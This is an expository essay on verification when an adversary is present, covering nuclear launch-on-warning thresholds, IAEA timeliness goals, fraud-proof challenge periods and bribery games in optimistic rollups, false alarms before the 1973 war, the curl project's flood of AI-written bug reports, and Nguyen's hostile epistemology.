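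Suppose that launching on a false alarm would be 100 times as bad as losing the silo missiles in a real attack. The president should then launch early only if the alarm has more than a 99% chance of being real. The joint alarm in the earlier example falls below that threshold even if the sensors fail independently, and far below it with a shared computer fault. If the two losses were equally bad, a chance above 50% would be enough.

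Supporters can reply that waiting might lose far more than the silo missiles, because the first warheads could kill the president or cut off communications with the surviving forces. Blair agrees that the command system is dangerously vulnerable, but he would protect it and get rid of the silo missiles, relying mainly on submarines for retaliation because they can wait months for orders. Robert McNamara made a similar choice in the 1960s. According to a witness, he said that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to make sure enough survived.

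Blair also doubts that the government can keep the option of prompt launch merely for show. He says the exercises and checklists that train everyone to expect a quick launch end up "jamming" the president into one. If he is right, the deterrent effect of prompt launch comes with a real chance of launching by mistake. Otherwise, a president could keep the deterrent effect while privately planning to wait. No one knows how often the threat prevents an attack or how often it might cause a mistaken launch.

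To gain time without settling this argument, IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, suggests better sensors, clearer displays for the president and advance agreement on what information he would need after a strike. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes readiness for prompt launch as unchanged since the Cold War. In August 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the administration was reviewing its guidance on using nuclear weapons but not doing a full review of nuclear policy, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026).

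### How quickly inspectors must notice a theft

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has far more time. It inspects civilian nuclear material to check that governments don't divert it to weapons, and it bases its deadlines on how long a government would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Time needed to make bomb parts | IAEA timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
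| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals apply to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which the IAEA can't rule out that a bomb could be made. The quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency can apply longer goals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

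The agency's long-standing sampling criteria treat a 90% chance of detection as high and a 20% chance as low. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each containing a kilogram of plutonium, and a government empties eight of them. Inspectors choosing cans at random need to open 25 for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, but only three for a 20% chance.

The timeliness goal for metal is longer than the time needed to make bomb parts from it. A government that removes plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about 20 days before the inspectors return. If visits were random and averaged one a month, there would be a 28% chance of a visit within the first ten days, and about a 25% chance of detection in that time if each visit had a 90% chance of detecting the removal. But the agency's conversion times leave out moving the material and assembling the bomb, so a working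 weapon would take longer.

Detection also has to leave time for a response. If other governments need three weeks to agree on a response, inspectors have between about one and ten weeks to notice a theft of used fuel. Metal can be made into a weapon in less than those three weeks, so periodic visits can't be enough, and inspectors need seals, cameras or other continuous monitoring. Governments can also make verification easier by keeping plutonium in a form that takes longer to turn into a weapon, just as a country that relies on submarines can take longer to confirm an attack.

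### Checking less as the deadline approaches

In 2011 Hewlett-Packard bought the software company Autonomy for $11 billion and later wrote off $8.8 billion. Shareholders alleged that the board had rushed its checks, reportedly limiting the financial review to six hours. *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) studies how a board should check acquisitions when the chief executive wants a deal whether or not it is good.

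In the model, the CEO finds one company in each period and privately learns whether it is good or bad. The board can buy only one company. It can pay to check what the CEO says, and it commits to its rules in advance. Suppose a good company is worth 100, a bad one is worth nothing, and half of all companies are good. A check costs 50, and each period of delay reduces the value of a deal by 20% for both sides.

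The best rule lasts for four periods. If the CEO calls a company bad, the board waits for the next one. If he calls it good, the board sometimes checks. It then buys the company unless it has caught him lying, in which case he never gets a deal.

| Period | Chance that the board checks a company the CEO calls good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 0%, and the board buys whatever the CEO has found |

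The board checks less often as the deadline approaches because a CEO caught lying loses his chance of a later deal, and that chance becomes more valuable over time. In period 3, an honest CEO with a bad company waits only one period for a guaranteed deal, worth 80% as much to him as a deal today. A 20% chance of a check makes lying worth no more than that. In period 1, the guaranteed deal is further away, so honesty is worth only 69% of an immediate deal and the board has to check more often.

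In general, let *q* be the share of good companies, *δ* the share of a deal's value that remains after one period's delay, and *T* the deadline. The chance of a check in period *i* is

(1 − *δ*)[1 − ((1 − *q*)*δ*)ᵀ⁻ⁱ] / [1 − (1 − *q*)*δ*].

The board chooses the deadline too. If *h* and *l* are the values of a good and a bad company, *r* is the average value and *c* is the cost of a check, then *T* is

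(1 − *q*)(*δr* − *l*) / [*qc*(1 − *δ*)], rounded up.

Halving the cost of a check in the example moves the deadline from period 4 to period 8.

Under the four-period rule, the board gains 69.8 on average, compared with 50 if it bought the first company it saw and 41.7 if it checked every company the CEO called good and waited indefinitely. If it could see quality for free, it would gain 83.3. The board ends up with a bad company one time in 16, but the promise of a deal in period 4 lets it check so rarely before then.

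This pattern holds only if a check costs no more than a good company is worth and the board has enough time to search. If a check costs somewhat more than a good company is worth, the board should start without checks. At first, when the CEO calls a company good, the board randomly either buys it or ends the search without a deal. Later it starts checking, and again checks less often over time. If checks are too expensive, it never uses them.

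If time is short and a bad company would do serious damage, the board should check more often as the deadline approaches, because the CEO has less to lose by lying as the chance of a later deal shrinks. Suppose that a bad company loses 100, a check costs 25 and the board has three periods. The board should check 44% of the companies that the CEO calls good in period 1, 60% in period 2 and all of them in period 3, and it should never buy a company he calls bad. With the same loss and checking cost, the pattern reverses once there are five or more periods, because the board is unlikely to reach the deadline without finding a good company.

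Li and Libgober show that checks can also decline when the board has less power to commit, but only if the CEO cares about future deals. A thief who writes to the clerk only once loses nothing if the firm refuses to deal with him again, so the approach of four o'clock is no reason to check his request less carefully.

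## Attacks on the checker's time and resources

A thief who can't give a convincing answer to the clerk's phone call may still be able to prevent the call. He could tie up the supplier's line until four o'clock, or send the firm so many suspicious invoices that the clerk can't call about them all. Neither attack makes a completed call less reliable.

Keeping the firm's phone line busy helps the thief only if the firm pays requests it couldn't check. If the firm refuses to pay without a recorded call, blocking the line costs it $1,000 a working day but earns the thief nothing. If the clerk pays because the deadline has come, the thief gets $200,000. Systems that rely on fraud proofs are like the firm that pays at the deadline, because they accept any claim that nobody disputes within the challenge period.

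### Why a challenge period lasts a week

An optimistic rollup runs transactions outside Ethereum, posts only the results there and relies on fraud proofs to catch false ones. The three largest rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025). If a false result became final, whoever posted it might be able to withdraw other people's money.

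Repeating the computation behind a result takes much less than a week, but the challenge period lasts that long because a challenger must also get her objection into an Ethereum block, and someone may try to stop her. Validators' influence over new blocks is proportional to the ether, Ethereum's currency, that they have deposited. An attacker with enough deposits could shut out every block that contained the objection. Users would then have to agree on a change to Ethereum's software to remove his influence. According to Arbitrum's documentation, seven days is the longest that people expect an attacker to hold up Ethereum before users organize a response, an estimate that goes back to Vitalik Buterin. A longer challenge period would protect against a longer blockade but delay every honest withdrawal.

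A dispute settled by bisection takes many moves, and an attacker could block any of them. If each of 50 moves had a one-week deadline, the dispute could last almost a year. Nehab and colleagues describe the usual solution, which comes from chess. Each side gets one clock for the whole dispute, which runs only when it is that side's turn. The clock allows a week, plus a few hours for making the moves. This works as long as the attacker can't block the honest side for more than a week in total. The referee has to allow both sides this much time because she can't distinguish an honest player whose messages are blocked from a dishonest one who refuses to answer.

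### The price of blocking a move

Bribery is a more practical way to block a challenger's move than taking over Ethereum. Every 12 seconds, a different validator proposes the next block and decides which transactions go into it. The challenger offers a fee for including her move, and an attacker can offer the proposer more to leave it out.

Berger and colleagues, most of whom work for Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, model this as a game. The defender has to get *N* moves into blocks within *T* rounds. She has a budget of *D* and the attacker has a budget of *A*. In each round she makes an offer, and the attacker sees it and can block the move by paying at least as much. Whoever wins the round pays their own offer, and the loser pays nothing. The attacker can let *N* − 1 moves through without losing, so he needs to win *T* − *N* + 1 rounds. Their first theorem states that he can force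 a win exactly when

*A* ≥ *D*(*T* − *N* + 1) / *N*.

To prove this, suppose the attacker has less than this amount. The defender offers *D*/*N* in every round, so her budget covers all *N* moves. To stop her, the attacker would have to win *T* − *N* + 1 rounds, spending at least *D*/*N* on each, which adds up to more than he has.

Now suppose that the attacker has at least this amount. He matches every offer of *D*/*N* or less and lets higher offers through. The defender can't win *N* rounds, because each win would use more than *D*/*N* and *N* wins would use more than *D*. The attacker therefore gets the *T* − *N* + 1 wins he needs, and his budget covers them because each uses at most *D*/*N*.

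Seven days contain 50,400 rounds of 12 seconds. If the defender has to make 50 moves, the attacker needs 50,351/50, or about 1,007, times her budget, because she pays for only 50 blocks and the attacker has to pay for nearly all of them. A defender with $1 million can therefore hold off anyone with less than about $1 billion. Halving the challenge period to three and a half days halves the ratio to about 503.

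For Arbitrum, Berger and colleagues assume 50,000 rounds, up to 60 moves and an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what he could steal. The defender then needs $12 million. Two features of Ethereum could reduce this amount.

| Assumption | Budget the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Every proposer takes the highest bribe | $12 million |
| 2% of proposers use the default software | $5.6 million |
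| A committee of 20 can include the move | About $0.6 million |

The default software fills a block with the transactions that pay the highest fees, so a bribe has no effect on it. The attacker instead has to fill the whole block with his own higher-fee transactions, which cost about 60 times the defender's fee at the block size of early 2025. If the defender makes the same offer in every round, the few blocks filled this way account for more than half of the attacker's costs. The committee, still a proposal in 2025, would help because any one of its 20 members could include the move, so the attacker would have to bribe them all.

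The theorem also shows roughly how much of the week is needed to guard against bribery. A defender with $100 million could defeat the same $10 billion attacker in a little over 20 hours. The rest of the week guards against someone taking control of Ethereum itself.

The model makes the attack easier than it would be in practice because it leaves out Ethereum's base fee, which rises exponentially while blocks stay full and would stop an attacker from filling them for long. But the model also assumes a single dispute, and an attacker who starts several at once can force the defender to make more moves. If he doubles the number of moves from 60 to 120, she needs $24 million instead of $12 million.

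### Burying the defender in false claims

Starting many disputes is itself an attack. In a Sybil attack, one person takes part under many names, in this case posting a different false claim under each. Refuting 1,000 claims one after another may delay the final result for years, while refuting them all at once takes enough money and computers for 1,000 disputes. Requiring a large deposit, or bond, with each claim makes the attack expensive but also keeps out honest people who can't afford the deposit.

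Optimism's protocol and Arbitrum's BoLD run disputes at the same time. Dave, the protocol of Nehab and colleagues, runs a tournament in which false claims also have to face one another. At least half the claims lose in each round, so a million false claims take about 20 rounds if each loser is eliminated immediately. An earlier version, PRT, worked this way, but it gave each claim a new week on its clock in every round, so a dispute could last 20 weeks.

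Dave shortens the rounds by giving each claim only eight hours of extra time per match. A claim that runs out of time loses one of 21 lives and stays in the tournament. According to the developers, the honest claim survives because a week of blocking can take at most 20 of its lives. Claims with similar numbers of lives face each other, which prevents the attacker from sacrificing half of his claims to preserve the lives of the other half.

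*The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a post by Dave's developers, compares the protocols under an attack in which someone gives up a million ether.

| Protocol | Bond | Defender's spending | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.08 ether | 1,000,000 ether | 1 week |
| BoLD | 3,600 ether | 150,000 ether | 1 week |
| PRT | 1 ether | 1 ether | 20 weeks |
| Dave | 3 ether | 7 ether | 3 weeks |

The winner of a dispute gets her expenses back only after it ends, so a defender must be able to raise enough money to last until then. Under BoLD, an attacker with more than about 6.5 times the defender's money could exhaust her funds and steal everything in the rollup. Nehab and colleagues argue that no realistic sum could do this under Dave, where an attacker can only cause delay.

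The developers of one of the competitors produced these figures, which they call approximate, before they had a complete implementation. In their paper, they put the defender's spending under Optimism at 51% or more of the attacker's, about half what the table implies. The three-week delay for Dave also looks too short. A million ether pays for about 333,000 false claims, and the developers' results for that number give a delay of nearly five weeks. Three weeks fits a faster variant that they have proposed but not fully analyzed. They also estimate that BoLD could use one of Dave's techniques to cut the defender's spending from about 15% of the attacker's to 0.1%, although it would still need bonds of 1,000 ether.

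Low bonds also make short delays cheap. Under the standard version of Dave, an attacker can hold up a result for almost 22 days with 16 false claims, losing only 48 ether in bonds. Raising the delay to 35 days takes about a million claims and three million ether. Someone who wants to steal from the rollup gains nothing from either attack, but a competitor or an extortionist might consider two extra weeks of delay worth 48 ether. Under BoLD, an attacker risks 3,600 ether on a single false claim and adds at most about a week.

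### What is in use

BoLD has protected Arbitrum's two main networks since February 12, 2025, when it replaced a system in which only approved validators could dispute a result, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025). *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, explains that the approved list had been a defense against delay, because the old rules would have let anyone willing to lose their deposits keep postponing a result. BoLD caps the total delay, which made it safer to let anyone participate. Arbitrum still doesn't endorse open participation for other networks built with its software. It warns that open participation invites spam and that its researchers chose the bonds and time limits for Arbitrum's own network.

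Dave's developers have so far deployed its predecessor, PRT. *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2*, a page on the rollup-tracking site L2BEAT, describes a network that has run since November 2025, offering a prize to anyone who can break it. Deposits count as donations, the bond is about 0.23 ether and the challenge period is about seven days. An earlier version is permanently frozen because its team found a bug, according to L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot*. BoLD therefore has a much longer record with large sums at stake, while the evidence for Dave is still mostly proofs and simulations.

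### Who would bother to challenge?

All these protocols need at least one honest challenger, and checking results costs her money. If she proves a result false, she receives part of the poster's deposit. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows how a cheat can get most of that deposit back. The simplest way is to challenge his own false result under another name. If the winner receives the whole deposit, the cheat loses almost nothing.

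When honest challengers have already objected, the cheat can auction off the right to win the reward. He promises that the highest bidder's dispute will finish first, and backs the promise with a deposit. If nine challengers value a $100,000 reward at between $99,000 and $100,000, depending on their costs, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, then on average the cheat collects $99,800 and the winner gains $100. Lee treats taking part as worthwhile if it costs a challenger less than the winner's $100 gain. But each challenger has only a one-in-nine chance of winning, so the expected gain is about $11 and the incentive to take part is weaker than Lee's condition suggests.

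Burning part of the deposit would stop the cheat from recovering it all, but would leave less for the challenger. Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1% of what it confiscates, though its governing body may decide to pay more. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) examines when a system can ensure both that honest challengers break even and that cheats lose a substantial sum. A system can't do both if only one challenger can win and challengers can pay to be first, because bidding for first place uses up the reward.

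Giving every successful challenger an equal share of the reward can cover honest challengers' costs and still penalize the cheat. Suppose 20 people challenge a false result, each with costs of up to $1,000, and the cheat has deposited $100,000. The rewards must total at least $20,000 for the honest challengers to break even. If 40% of the challengers secretly work for the cheat, he gets back 40% of the payout. To ensure he still loses at least $80,000, the system must pay out no more than $50,000 and burn the rest. With more than 50 challengers, no payout would meet both conditions, so the deposit would have to be larger.

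Even this guarantee applies only when there is a fraud to catch. Someone who checks a year of honest results earns nothing, and if challengers quit for that reason, cheating becomes safe again, as in the inspection game. People with money in the rollup have another reason to check, but each would prefer that someone else do it.

### False alarms before October 1973

An adversary can also exhaust a checker with false alarms. In 1973, Egypt's army repeatedly gathered along the Suez Canal for exercises and then stood down. Israel depended on reservists, who had to leave their jobs to serve, so responding to each exercise would have been expensive. That spring, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness even though military intelligence thought an attack unlikely. No attack came, and accounts usually put the cost at $10 million or more.

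In early October, Egypt assembled its forces under cover of another exercise, and Israeli intelligence again thought war unlikely. Israel began calling up reservists on a large scale only on the morning of October 6, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

Suppose that each mobilization costs $10 million and that being unprepared for an attack costs $1 billion. Israel should then mobilize whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%, the ratio *c*/*L* from the inspection game. Egypt would have to stage at least 99 exercises for every attack before ignoring them made sense. On these figures, a handful of false alarms was not a good reason to stop mobilizing, even though each mobilization seemed like a waste afterwards.

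The false alarm in the spring also gave more weight to the next reassurance from the intelligence officers who had correctly dismissed it. These officers were convinced that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, so the exercises explain only part of the surprise.

Cheaper responses make this kind of attack harder. If Israel could have made a useful first response for $1 million, Egypt would have needed 999 exercises for each real attack. America's early missile warning conferences were a cheap first response.

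### A flood of reports about curl

False alarms can exhaust a checker even when nobody is trying to deceive her. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. For years, the project paid a bounty to people who reported security flaws. Language models then made it easy to write expert-looking reports of flaws that didn't exist.

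In January 2026, the team received seven reports in 16 hours. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) reports that the team worked through them all and concluded that none identified a security flaw, although some described ordinary bugs. By then the team had received 20 reports that year. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg had already asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of the month.

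The worthless reports largely disappeared, but the workload grew. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them described real security flaws, at least as high a share as before the flood. By May, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes several days in October when about ten arrived daily.

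In the talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, with better ones taking longer. At four hours each, ten reports a day take 40 hours, a full day's work for five people. If 15% are real, the team spends about 27 hours for every flaw it confirms. In January, ignoring the reports would have saved the team nearly all that time. By October, ignoring them would have left real flaws in a program that billions of devices use, which is why Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore reports in *ignore the slop* (2026).

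The curl team chose to spread the work instead. Since October 26, it has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). More than 90% of recent reports were below high severity, so outsiders can now help assess most of them, but attackers can also read about these flaws before anyone has fixed them.

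On November 5, the team received 45 reports in a single email. They came from a free scanning service that curl had asked to join, run by the AI company Anthropic. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg says the service rated 44 of the flaws low in severity and one medium. Each report came with material for reproducing the flaw, and many included a suggested fix. A working demonstration is a kind of certificate, because the team can run it instead of arguing about whether the flaw exists. The team still has to judge whether the flaw endangers anyone, and Stenberg finds AI-written reports weakest on that question.

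Most of these people wanted to help, or at least to earn a bounty. Someone who wanted the team to overlook a particular flaw could easily produce the same flood on purpose.

### Deposits, limits and random selection

A deposit makes people pay for false alarms. Suppose that a project pays $1,000 for a real flaw and keeps a $50 deposit if the report turns out to be wrong. Reporting is worthwhile only for someone with at least a 5% chance of being right, which rules out most guesswork. To cover the team's time as well, at four hours per report and $50 an hour, the deposit would have to be $200, which would raise the minimum chance to 17%. Only 15% to 16% of recent reports to curl were right, so the average reporter there would expect to lose money on these terms. If a project pays no bounty, even a small deposit means that volunteers risk losing money with no chance of earning any.

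Deposits shut out people with little money but barely slow down a rich attacker. At $200 a report, ten worthless reports a day would cost him $2,000 a day. The project could hire help with that money, but people who understand its code well enough may be hard to find. BoLD's bond of 3,600 ether excludes almost every individual, although people can pool their money to post one.

Rate limits don't depend on wealth. curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals for changes to its code, whether or not they use AI. This restricts honest people who have a lot to offer, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. Extra accounts don't get around a limit on the total number of claims, but an attacker can still fill the queue and make everyone else wait. Lerner and Futoransky (2025), in *BATTLE for Bitcoin*, propose such a limit for disputes on Bitcoin and accept that it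 may slow the system down. To help defenders who have little money, they give the winner of each dispute the loser's deposit before the next round begins, so she can pay for twice as many disputes in each round without more money at the start.

Checkers can also give priority to people with a good record. Arbitrum's old list of approved validators was an extreme version that left everyone else dependent on those on it. Relying on reputation keeps out newcomers, including those who have found something important, and a patient adversary can earn a good record before abusing it. Punishing people through their reputation can also go too far. Stenberg found that publicly ridiculing bad reports helped a little, but ITPro reports that one person he ridiculed insists their professional life has been "ruined".

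Choosing reports at random excludes nobody in advance. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) study security teams that receive far more alerts than they can investigate in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*. Investigating alerts in a fixed order of priority has the same weakness as calling only about the most suspicious emails, so they calculate randomized policies that remain effective even against an attacker who knows the policy and sees every alert.

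Random selection is much weaker against someone who can add false reports for almost nothing. A team that can examine 100 of 1,000 reports has a 10% chance of examining any one of them. If an attacker adds 9,000 worthless reports, that chance drops to 1%. With a $5 deposit on every report, the attacker would lose about $450 on the 90 or so of his reports that the team examined and get the rest back. If the team instead kept $5 from every report, examined or not, he would pay $45,000, but a $5 fee would deter few people who had found a real flaw.

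## What to believe when checking has to stop

A team that can examine only 100 of its 1,000 reports still has to decide what to think of the other 900. Everyone is in this position with most of what they hear. In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen admits that in one week he bought his children a new brand of vitamins without looking into it and saw a new doctor without checking the doctor's background. Both decisions mattered to him, but no one has time to investigate everything.

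Hostile epistemology is his name for the study of how features of the environment exploit people's cognitive weaknesses. These features include other people, institutions, customs and technologies, and nobody has to intend the harm. A food company that keeps whichever recipe sells best may end up exploiting its customers' taste for sugar and salt without planning to.

### Shortcuts that end inquiry

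Nguyen is most interested in weaknesses that no amount of care would remove. He builds on the philosopher of science William Wimsatt, who argued that limited beings can't reason by approximating how an unlimited being would. They need heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort by assuming a particular kind of situation and fail when the situation changes.

When Nguyen buys spirits, for example, he assumes that the better the label looks, the worse the drink will be, because many new companies know more about marketing than about distilling. Using this rule is much quicker than researching every brand, but it made him miss an excellent local rye for years because the distiller's sibling was an artist. If enough buyers adopt the same rule, companies will start designing plain labels.

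People also need a heuristic for when to stop thinking about a topic, often before they have thought about it much. Nguyen believes that many people stop when they have a feeling of clarity, that everything fits together. This is reasonable up to a point, since people who understand something usually feel that they do. But a story can also give people this feeling when they don't understand the topic.

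A manipulator can leave out the awkward facts that an accurate account has to include, and design a story purely to fit together. Nguyen adapted this argument from his mother, who told him that fast food would always be more delicious than her cooking because its makers didn't have to make it nutritious. A conspiracy theory connects a thousand scattered facts to one cause, and believers can easily pass it on. Listeners who treat clarity as a signal to stop will look no further. To keep them from starting again, the manipulator can also teach them to distrust outsiders who disagree. Nguyen calls a community built on such distrust an echo chamber.

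Nguyen's evidence that people treat clarity as a signal to stop inquiring is suggestive at best. He points to conspiracy theories and to institutions that adopt crude measures of success without examining them. Both fit his account, but people may also accept a clear story because they want it to be true or because their friends believe it. In the interview *Trust, Expertise and Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen and Brennan discuss a more direct finding: jurors tended to trust expert witnesses who gave clear, unqualified answers more than they trusted the real experts. Nguyen's larger argument doesn't depend on clarity, though, because manipulators have a reason to fake any signal that reliably ends inquiry.

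### Oliver and his sources

The philosopher Quassim Cassam invented a character called Oliver, who believes that the September 11, 2001 attacks were an inside job. Cassam attributes this belief to Oliver's epistemic vices, which are traits or habits of thought that get in the way of knowledge. Oliver is gullible and prejudiced, and he should know better, because reputable studies have refuted his theory.

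Nguyen asks how Oliver is supposed to know which studies are reputable. Nguyen relies on universities, science journalists and medical associations to tell him which experts to believe, and he can't verify their judgment. Oliver also relies on others, but a fake institution may have copied the signs he uses to recognize a real one. Once he trusts it, he takes every refutation to be the work of liars. Nguyen claims only that this would explain Oliver's belief as well as vice does, not that it happened.

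The remedy depends on the explanation. Teaching Oliver to think more carefully may do little good if he is already careful but trusts the wrong people.

### Can an adversary exploit every stopping rule?

Nguyen presents his argument informally. Its core is roughly this:

1. Anyone with limited time and money has to stop inquiring into most questions before the answer is certain.
2. Any stopping rule that such a person can afford will sometimes accept a false claim.
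3. An adversary who learns the rule can produce false claims that pass it.
4. An adversary can therefore exploit any affordable stopping rule.

People have to stop checking early on most questions, but some quick checks never accept a false claim. For example, someone can prove that 8,633 is not prime by giving its factors, 89 and 97. Multiplying them takes a minute, and nobody can supply such factors for a prime number. Proofs this easy to check are rare among the questions that interest Nguyen, since no short document can prove to a layperson that a climate model is sound.

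Refusing to believe anything would avoid every false acceptance, but an adversary who gains from inaction can exploit that refusal. For a company with a dangerous product, it may be enough that customers conclude nobody knows whether the product is safe.

An adversary who knows the rule for checking may still not know how to beat it, because the rule may be to check at random. Deception also costs money. Suppose faking a sign of quality costs $100,000 and earns $50 from each person fooled. The fake is profitable only if it fools more than 2,000 people, so a sign that few people rely on is safer than an equally good one that everybody relies on.

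The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "exploit" might mean fooling the checker occasionally or making a profit from it. Suppose the clerk calls about every $200,000 request and a thief who fails loses $50,000. If 5% of false requests pass, the thief gains an average of $10,000 per attempt and loses an average of $47,500, so he is better off not trying. He profits on average only if more than 20% of false requests pass.

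A checker can rely on this kind of deterrence when the adversary has something to lose, as a government that has signed a treaty does. It offers little protection against a thief the police will never find, or against someone who posts a conspiracy video and loses nothing when a viewer isn't convinced. So it is weakest in the cases that worry Nguyen most.

The claim that survives is close to his conclusion that limited beings will never reach a final set of safe heuristics. He learned to distrust slick corporate presentations, and after a flood of rough-looking videos of someone talking into a webcam in a basement, he is growing suspicious of those too. He describes this as an unending arms race, but one side can still do better than the other, and a new heuristic is an improvement if it is harder to fake than the old one.

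### Inspectors who work for the seller

Letting someone else do the checking can save effort. Suppose a good used car is worth $10,000 and a bad one $4,000, half the cars are good, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will pay up to $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they will keep them, leaving only bad cars for sale. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970. An honest $200 inspection would prevent it, but the dealer may own both the inspection company and the agency that certifies inspectors.

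The same regress arises with experts. Nguyen points out that if we rely on an institution to vouch for them, we still have to decide which institution to trust.

How much another layer of checking helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a fifth of inspectors secretly work for dealers. Honest certifiers approve only honest inspectors, and crooked certifiers approve everyone. If a fifth of certifiers are crooked and each inspector is assigned a certifier at random, only 4.8% of approved inspectors will be crooked. Requiring approval from two independent certifiers cuts that to 1%. But if every crooked inspector uses certifiers that his dealer owns, 20% of approved inspectors will still be crooked, no matter how many approvals the buyer requires.

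The buyer therefore needs independence more than extra layers of checking, and she can sometimes create it. If she picks at random from the 60 inspectors in her area, and the dealer controls three of them, she has only a 5% chance of picking one of his. She can also ask the dealer to promise to buy the car back if it breaks down within 90 days. Then she doesn't have to know whether any inspector is honest, though she does have to trust a court to enforce the promise.

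The regress can also end in something laypeople can judge, such as whether the car still runs after a year. Nguyen once thought such tests could identify good experts in some fields, but he has become more pessimistic because people who don't understand a field may choose the wrong test. In the interview with Brennan, he describes a computer model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which less rigorous scientists publish more, the most published get the best jobs, and students imitate them, so the quality of the science falls quickly. Anyone who judged these scientists by how much they published would trust the wrong ones.

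Asking experts to explain themselves has a similar drawback. Nguyen argues that experts who must justify every decision to outsiders will either invent simple reasons or avoid decisions they can't explain simply. He still wants some transparency, because without it outsiders can't detect corruption. But if the public accepts only what it can understand, it loses much of the benefit of having experts.

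### Ignoring, expelling and acting unpredictably

People who think they are surrounded by deceivers often stop judging claims one at a time. They may ignore a whole source, get rid of everyone they suspect, or try to become unpredictable. These responses are sometimes sensible, though they can look like paranoia.

Ignoring a source makes most sense when it would send the same message whether or not the claim was true, as a hijacked mailbox would. Courts keep some evidence from juries because a skilled lawyer could use it to mislead them. The risk is that the source is right, as when Admiral Theobald disregarded accurate intelligence about the Aleutians.

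Organizations that accept only official figures have this problem too. By his own account, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams found evidence during the Vietnam War that the enemy had about 600,000 fighters, more than twice the accepted number. A colleague objected that even a reduced figure of 500,000 "wasn't official", and the agency eventually agreed to 299,000. Accepting only official figures stops everyone from bringing their own numbers to an argument, but it gives great power to whoever produces the official ones. In this case that was the military, and the figure would help measure its own progress in the war.

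Expelling suspects can be the right choice for a chief executive who takes over a department where fraud is routine, since investigating each employee might take years. But when the guilty are rare, most of those expelled are innocent. Suppose ten of a firm's 1,000 employees help thieves, and a loyalty test catches eight of them but also fails 5% of honest employees. The firm would dismiss about 50 honest people along with the eight accomplices. The two accomplices who remain may be the ones best at passing tests.

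When people make accusations carelessly, the public has trouble recognizing the true ones. In 1947, President Truman ordered loyalty screening for all federal civilian employees, and even "sympathetic association" with a suspect organization could count against them. There were real spies, including Julius Rosenberg, whom the government executed in 1953 with his wife Ethel. But many Americans doubted his guilt, and the government didn't publish the decoded Soviet messages confirming it until 1995.

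Unpredictability works best when it is confined to the timing of checks. An inspector can randomize her visits while making clear what will happen if she finds a violation. President Nixon wanted to be unpredictable in a much broader way. He told an aide that the North Vietnamese should believe he "might do anything to stop the war" and expected them to beg for peace within days, but the war continued for years.

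Refusing requests at random also hurts honest people. If the clerk refused a random fifth, 20% of both the frauds and the genuine payments would fail. Calling to check a random fifth instead would stop 19% of the frauds and hold up only 2% of the genuine payments.

### Refusing to be persuaded

Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defends ignoring arguments. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised account of ancient history and thought it was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and thought they were obviously right, until the replies to the rebuttals convinced him of Velikovsky's account again. This ended when he read other eccentric historians, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors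 of archaeology believe.

By Bayes' rule, the same book can be good evidence for one reader and worthless as evidence for another, depending on how often each finds false theories convincing. Suppose that one unorthodox theory in 100 is true, and that a reader finds 90% of true theories convincing. If the reader also finds 90% of false theories convincing, a theory that convinces them still has only a 1% chance of being true. If an expert finds 90% of true theories but only 5% of false ones convincing, the chance rises to about 15%.

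Reading several rival theories also tests the reader's judgment. If five incompatible theories all seem proved, at least four are false, and the reader has learned how easily a false theory can seem convincing. This test takes a few books, whereas Alexander thought he would need thirty years to build his own knowledge of the ancient Near East.

Nguyen traces the phrase "hostile epistemic environment" to the philosopher Heather Battaly. She argues that closed-mindedness, an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant ideas, is normally a vice but can be a virtue in such an environment. A person who knows that the earth is warming may do better to leave a forum full of skilled deniers than to answer them one by one.

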